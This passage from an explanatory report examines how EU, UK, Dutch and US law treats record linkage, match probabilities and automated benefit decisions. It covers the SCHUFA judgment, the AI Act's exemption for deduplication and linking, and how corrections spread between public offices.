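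Record linkage often divides the work in the same way. Suppose a central data office sends match probabilities to a benefit office, which stops nearly every claim linked to undeclared earnings with a probability above 95%. By the Court's reasoning, the data office may have made an automated decision when it produced the probability. But a match probability estimates whether two records belong to the same person, whereas a credit score predicts a person's behaviour, and the benefit office still has to judge what the linked record means for the claim. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle whether it covers match probabilities, but a court would probably want to know how often caseworkers overrule them. If they did so in fewer than one case in 100, like Poland's employment clerks, it would be hard to argue that the probability was only advice.

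In a later case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The field weights in probabilistic linkage could provide such an explanation, but the reasons a language model gives for an answer may not reflect how it reached that answer.

### The UK's 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR's rules on accuracy and correction when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Unlike the American matching rules, the Act doesn't require an office to wait 30 days before it stops a payment.

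Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. They would probably apply to an office that used separate match weights for each ethnic group and automatically stopped payments based on the results.

These rules cover only decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what that means. It would be hard to argue that an officer who signs thousands of notices a day, as in West Bengal, is meaningfully involved. UK courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit.

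### The AI Act's exemption for linking and deduplication

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on uses it lists as "high-risk". These include judging whether people qualify for essential public benefits and helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, logging and human oversight.

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that only does one of four things: a narrow procedural task, improving work a human has finished, looking for patterns in past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. Recital 53, in the law's preamble, gives detecting duplicates among many applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that the recital also includes linking data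 among its examples of preparatory work.

The case for the exemption is that offices have used simple software to remove duplicate applications for decades. If a language model had to meet every high-risk requirement to do the same job, an office might keep its older program, even if that program made more errors on names from another alphabet. According to the recital, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, such tasks pose "only limited risks", which don't increase in a high-risk setting. The GDPR also still applies to exempt systems.

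This reasoning works well for two copies of the same PDF, but less well when software has to decide whether two applicants are the same person. Suppose 200,000 people apply for a benefit and a model wrongly marks 0.1% of them as duplicates. Twins who live together would be among the most likely to be wrongly marked. The office may then close 200 applications without considering whether those people qualify, so errors in a procedural task would decide who gets paid.

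The European Commission's draft deals with part of this problem by interpreting the exemptions narrowly. Under the draft, a provider can't obtain an exemption just by adding a human sign-off. The draft also gives examples of what does and doesn't qualify.

| System | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Marks exact duplicates among the documents in a visa file, without hiding any | Can be exempt |
| Answers a case handler's factual questions, such as an applicant's age | Exempt |
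| Summarises a conversation with a claimant for a case handler who was present and can check it | Exempt |
| Flags benefit applications with possible irregularities for a person to investigate | High-risk |
| Cross-references outside databases and generates a decision on social benefits | High-risk |

Two of the exempt systems, chatbots that answer factual questions and tools that summarize conversations, can pass on serious errors. If a faulty merge had given Julia Nowak her father's birth date, a chatbot would report that she is 75. The case handler is supposed to check the answer, but the record would show the same date. Social workers found false warnings about suicidal thoughts in conversation summaries.

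The draft classifies fraud flags as high-risk because they can lead to further scrutiny, delay or suspension. Linking a stranger's salary to a claim can have the same consequences. If the linking and flagging software work together, the draft assesses them as one system, so the linking software loses its exemption.

The harder case is when a register office links everyone's records for general use and a benefit office relies on those links years later. The draft still allows an exemption for a procedural function that is separable and doesn't feed into individual cases. Maintaining a population register is not in itself on the high-risk list, and apparently neither is cleaning a voter roll. Classification under the AI Act depends on the purpose the provider intended, whereas under the SCHUFA judgment, what counts as a decision depends on how heavily the next body relies on the result. The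 same match probability could therefore count as a decision under the GDPR and come from a system that is exempt under the AI Act.

Suppliers cannot always avoid legal duties by relying on a model's intended purpose. If a company markets a general-purpose model for a broad range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones, the European Commission treats the high-risk uses as intended. A benefit office that adapts a general chatbot to judge eligibility can become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

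### Profiling, self-assessment and dates

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her health, economic situation or movements. Deciding whether two records belong to the same woman is probably not profiling, because it evaluates the records rather than her, but estimating her missing income probably is. A benefit office might therefore be able to exempt a model that links claims, but not one that fills in claimants' incomes.

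Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. Under the draft, they must document their reasons, including why the system doesn't profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database, where an office can look it up before buying. Regulators can overrule a provider and fine one that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

The Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, so fixed rules like those behind Robodebt and the West Bengal flags would generally fall outside it. Splink is harder to classify because it estimates its weights from data.

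The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 in its timeline and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The Commission's draft gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems that public authorities already use.

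The guidance is late too. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that it was due on 2 February 2026, but the Commission didn't publish the draft until 19 May. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even the final version won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

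### The Dutch duty to report doubts

Under the GDPR, corrections mostly go from the office that fixed a record to those that received it. Dutch law also requires reports in the other direction. Public bodies in the Netherlands normally have to use the official values in the national personal records database instead of asking people for the same details again. This saves people trouble but also spreads the database's errors. The law therefore requires a body that reasonably doubts an official value to report it to the municipality responsible for the entry. The municipality investigates and can mark the value as under investigation to warn other users.

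This duty doesn't depend on the person noticing the error. In Missouri, a clerk found that a flagged voter had registered at his own naturalisation ceremony. A rule like the Dutch one would have required her to report this to the agency that held the wrong citizenship record, as well as fixing her own list.

Language models could find many more inconsistencies to report, but false alarms would be a problem. If a model checked the records of 18 million people and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, municipalities would receive 18,000 unfounded reports. At 15 minutes each, these would take 4,500 hours to clear. An office could first check a sample of the flagged records, then report only the kinds of inconsistency that usually turn out to be real.

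### How far one correction travels

Suppose the stranger who lost her benefit because of Marta's salary lives in the EU and proves that the salary isn't hers. The office removes the false link, but the error has already spread.

| Where the error is | What the GDPR requires | What can stop the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit office's file | Correction without undue delay | A caseworker's notes may still mention hidden earnings |
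| Offices that received the file | The benefit office must notify them | It may have no log of who received the file |
| An authority that obtained the file for a particular inquiry | No notification, because the GDPR doesn't count it as a recipient | It may never learn of the mistake |
| The next matching run | Accurate data | The software may make the same link again |
| Published fraud statistics | Nothing, if they are anonymous | The office may never revise them |
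| A fraud model trained on her case | Depends on whether the model contains personal data | The model doesn't change until someone retrains it |

Corrections can also get lost between offices. If each office passes on 90% of the corrections it receives, only 73% remain after three transfers. The provenance log that helps staff undo a model's changes would help here too if it recorded every transfer.

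Article 16 gives her a right to have the data corrected, but benefit law governs the office's decision to stop her payments based on that data. Unless the office reopens the case itself, she may have to appeal, and the deadline may have passed before she discovered the mistake.

Correcting her entry in the training data would barely change the fraud model. In the earlier example, false matches produced 495 of the 1,495 fraud labels, and 494 of those would still be wrong after her correction. Even if the office retrained the model at once, the new model would be nearly the same and would go on flagging people like her. The office would have to audit the links behind the other labels, which no single person's right to correction obliges it to do.

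Whether the GDPR gives her any claim over the model itself depends on the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that regulators must judge case by case whether a trained model contains personal data. The problem is smaller for a language model that looks up the register each time it answers, because it retrieves the corrected value at once, unlike a model fine-tuned on the old links.

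In the United States, the Privacy Act requires an agency that corrects a record at a person's request to tell the other bodies to which it disclosed the record, if it had to log the disclosure. An agency doesn't have to log disclosures to its own staff. People whom SSA wrongly lists as dead can have their bank accounts closed and be refused credit, according to SSA OIG. Once SSA corrects its file, it gives them a letter stating that the death report was a mistake, which they can take to the bank themselves.
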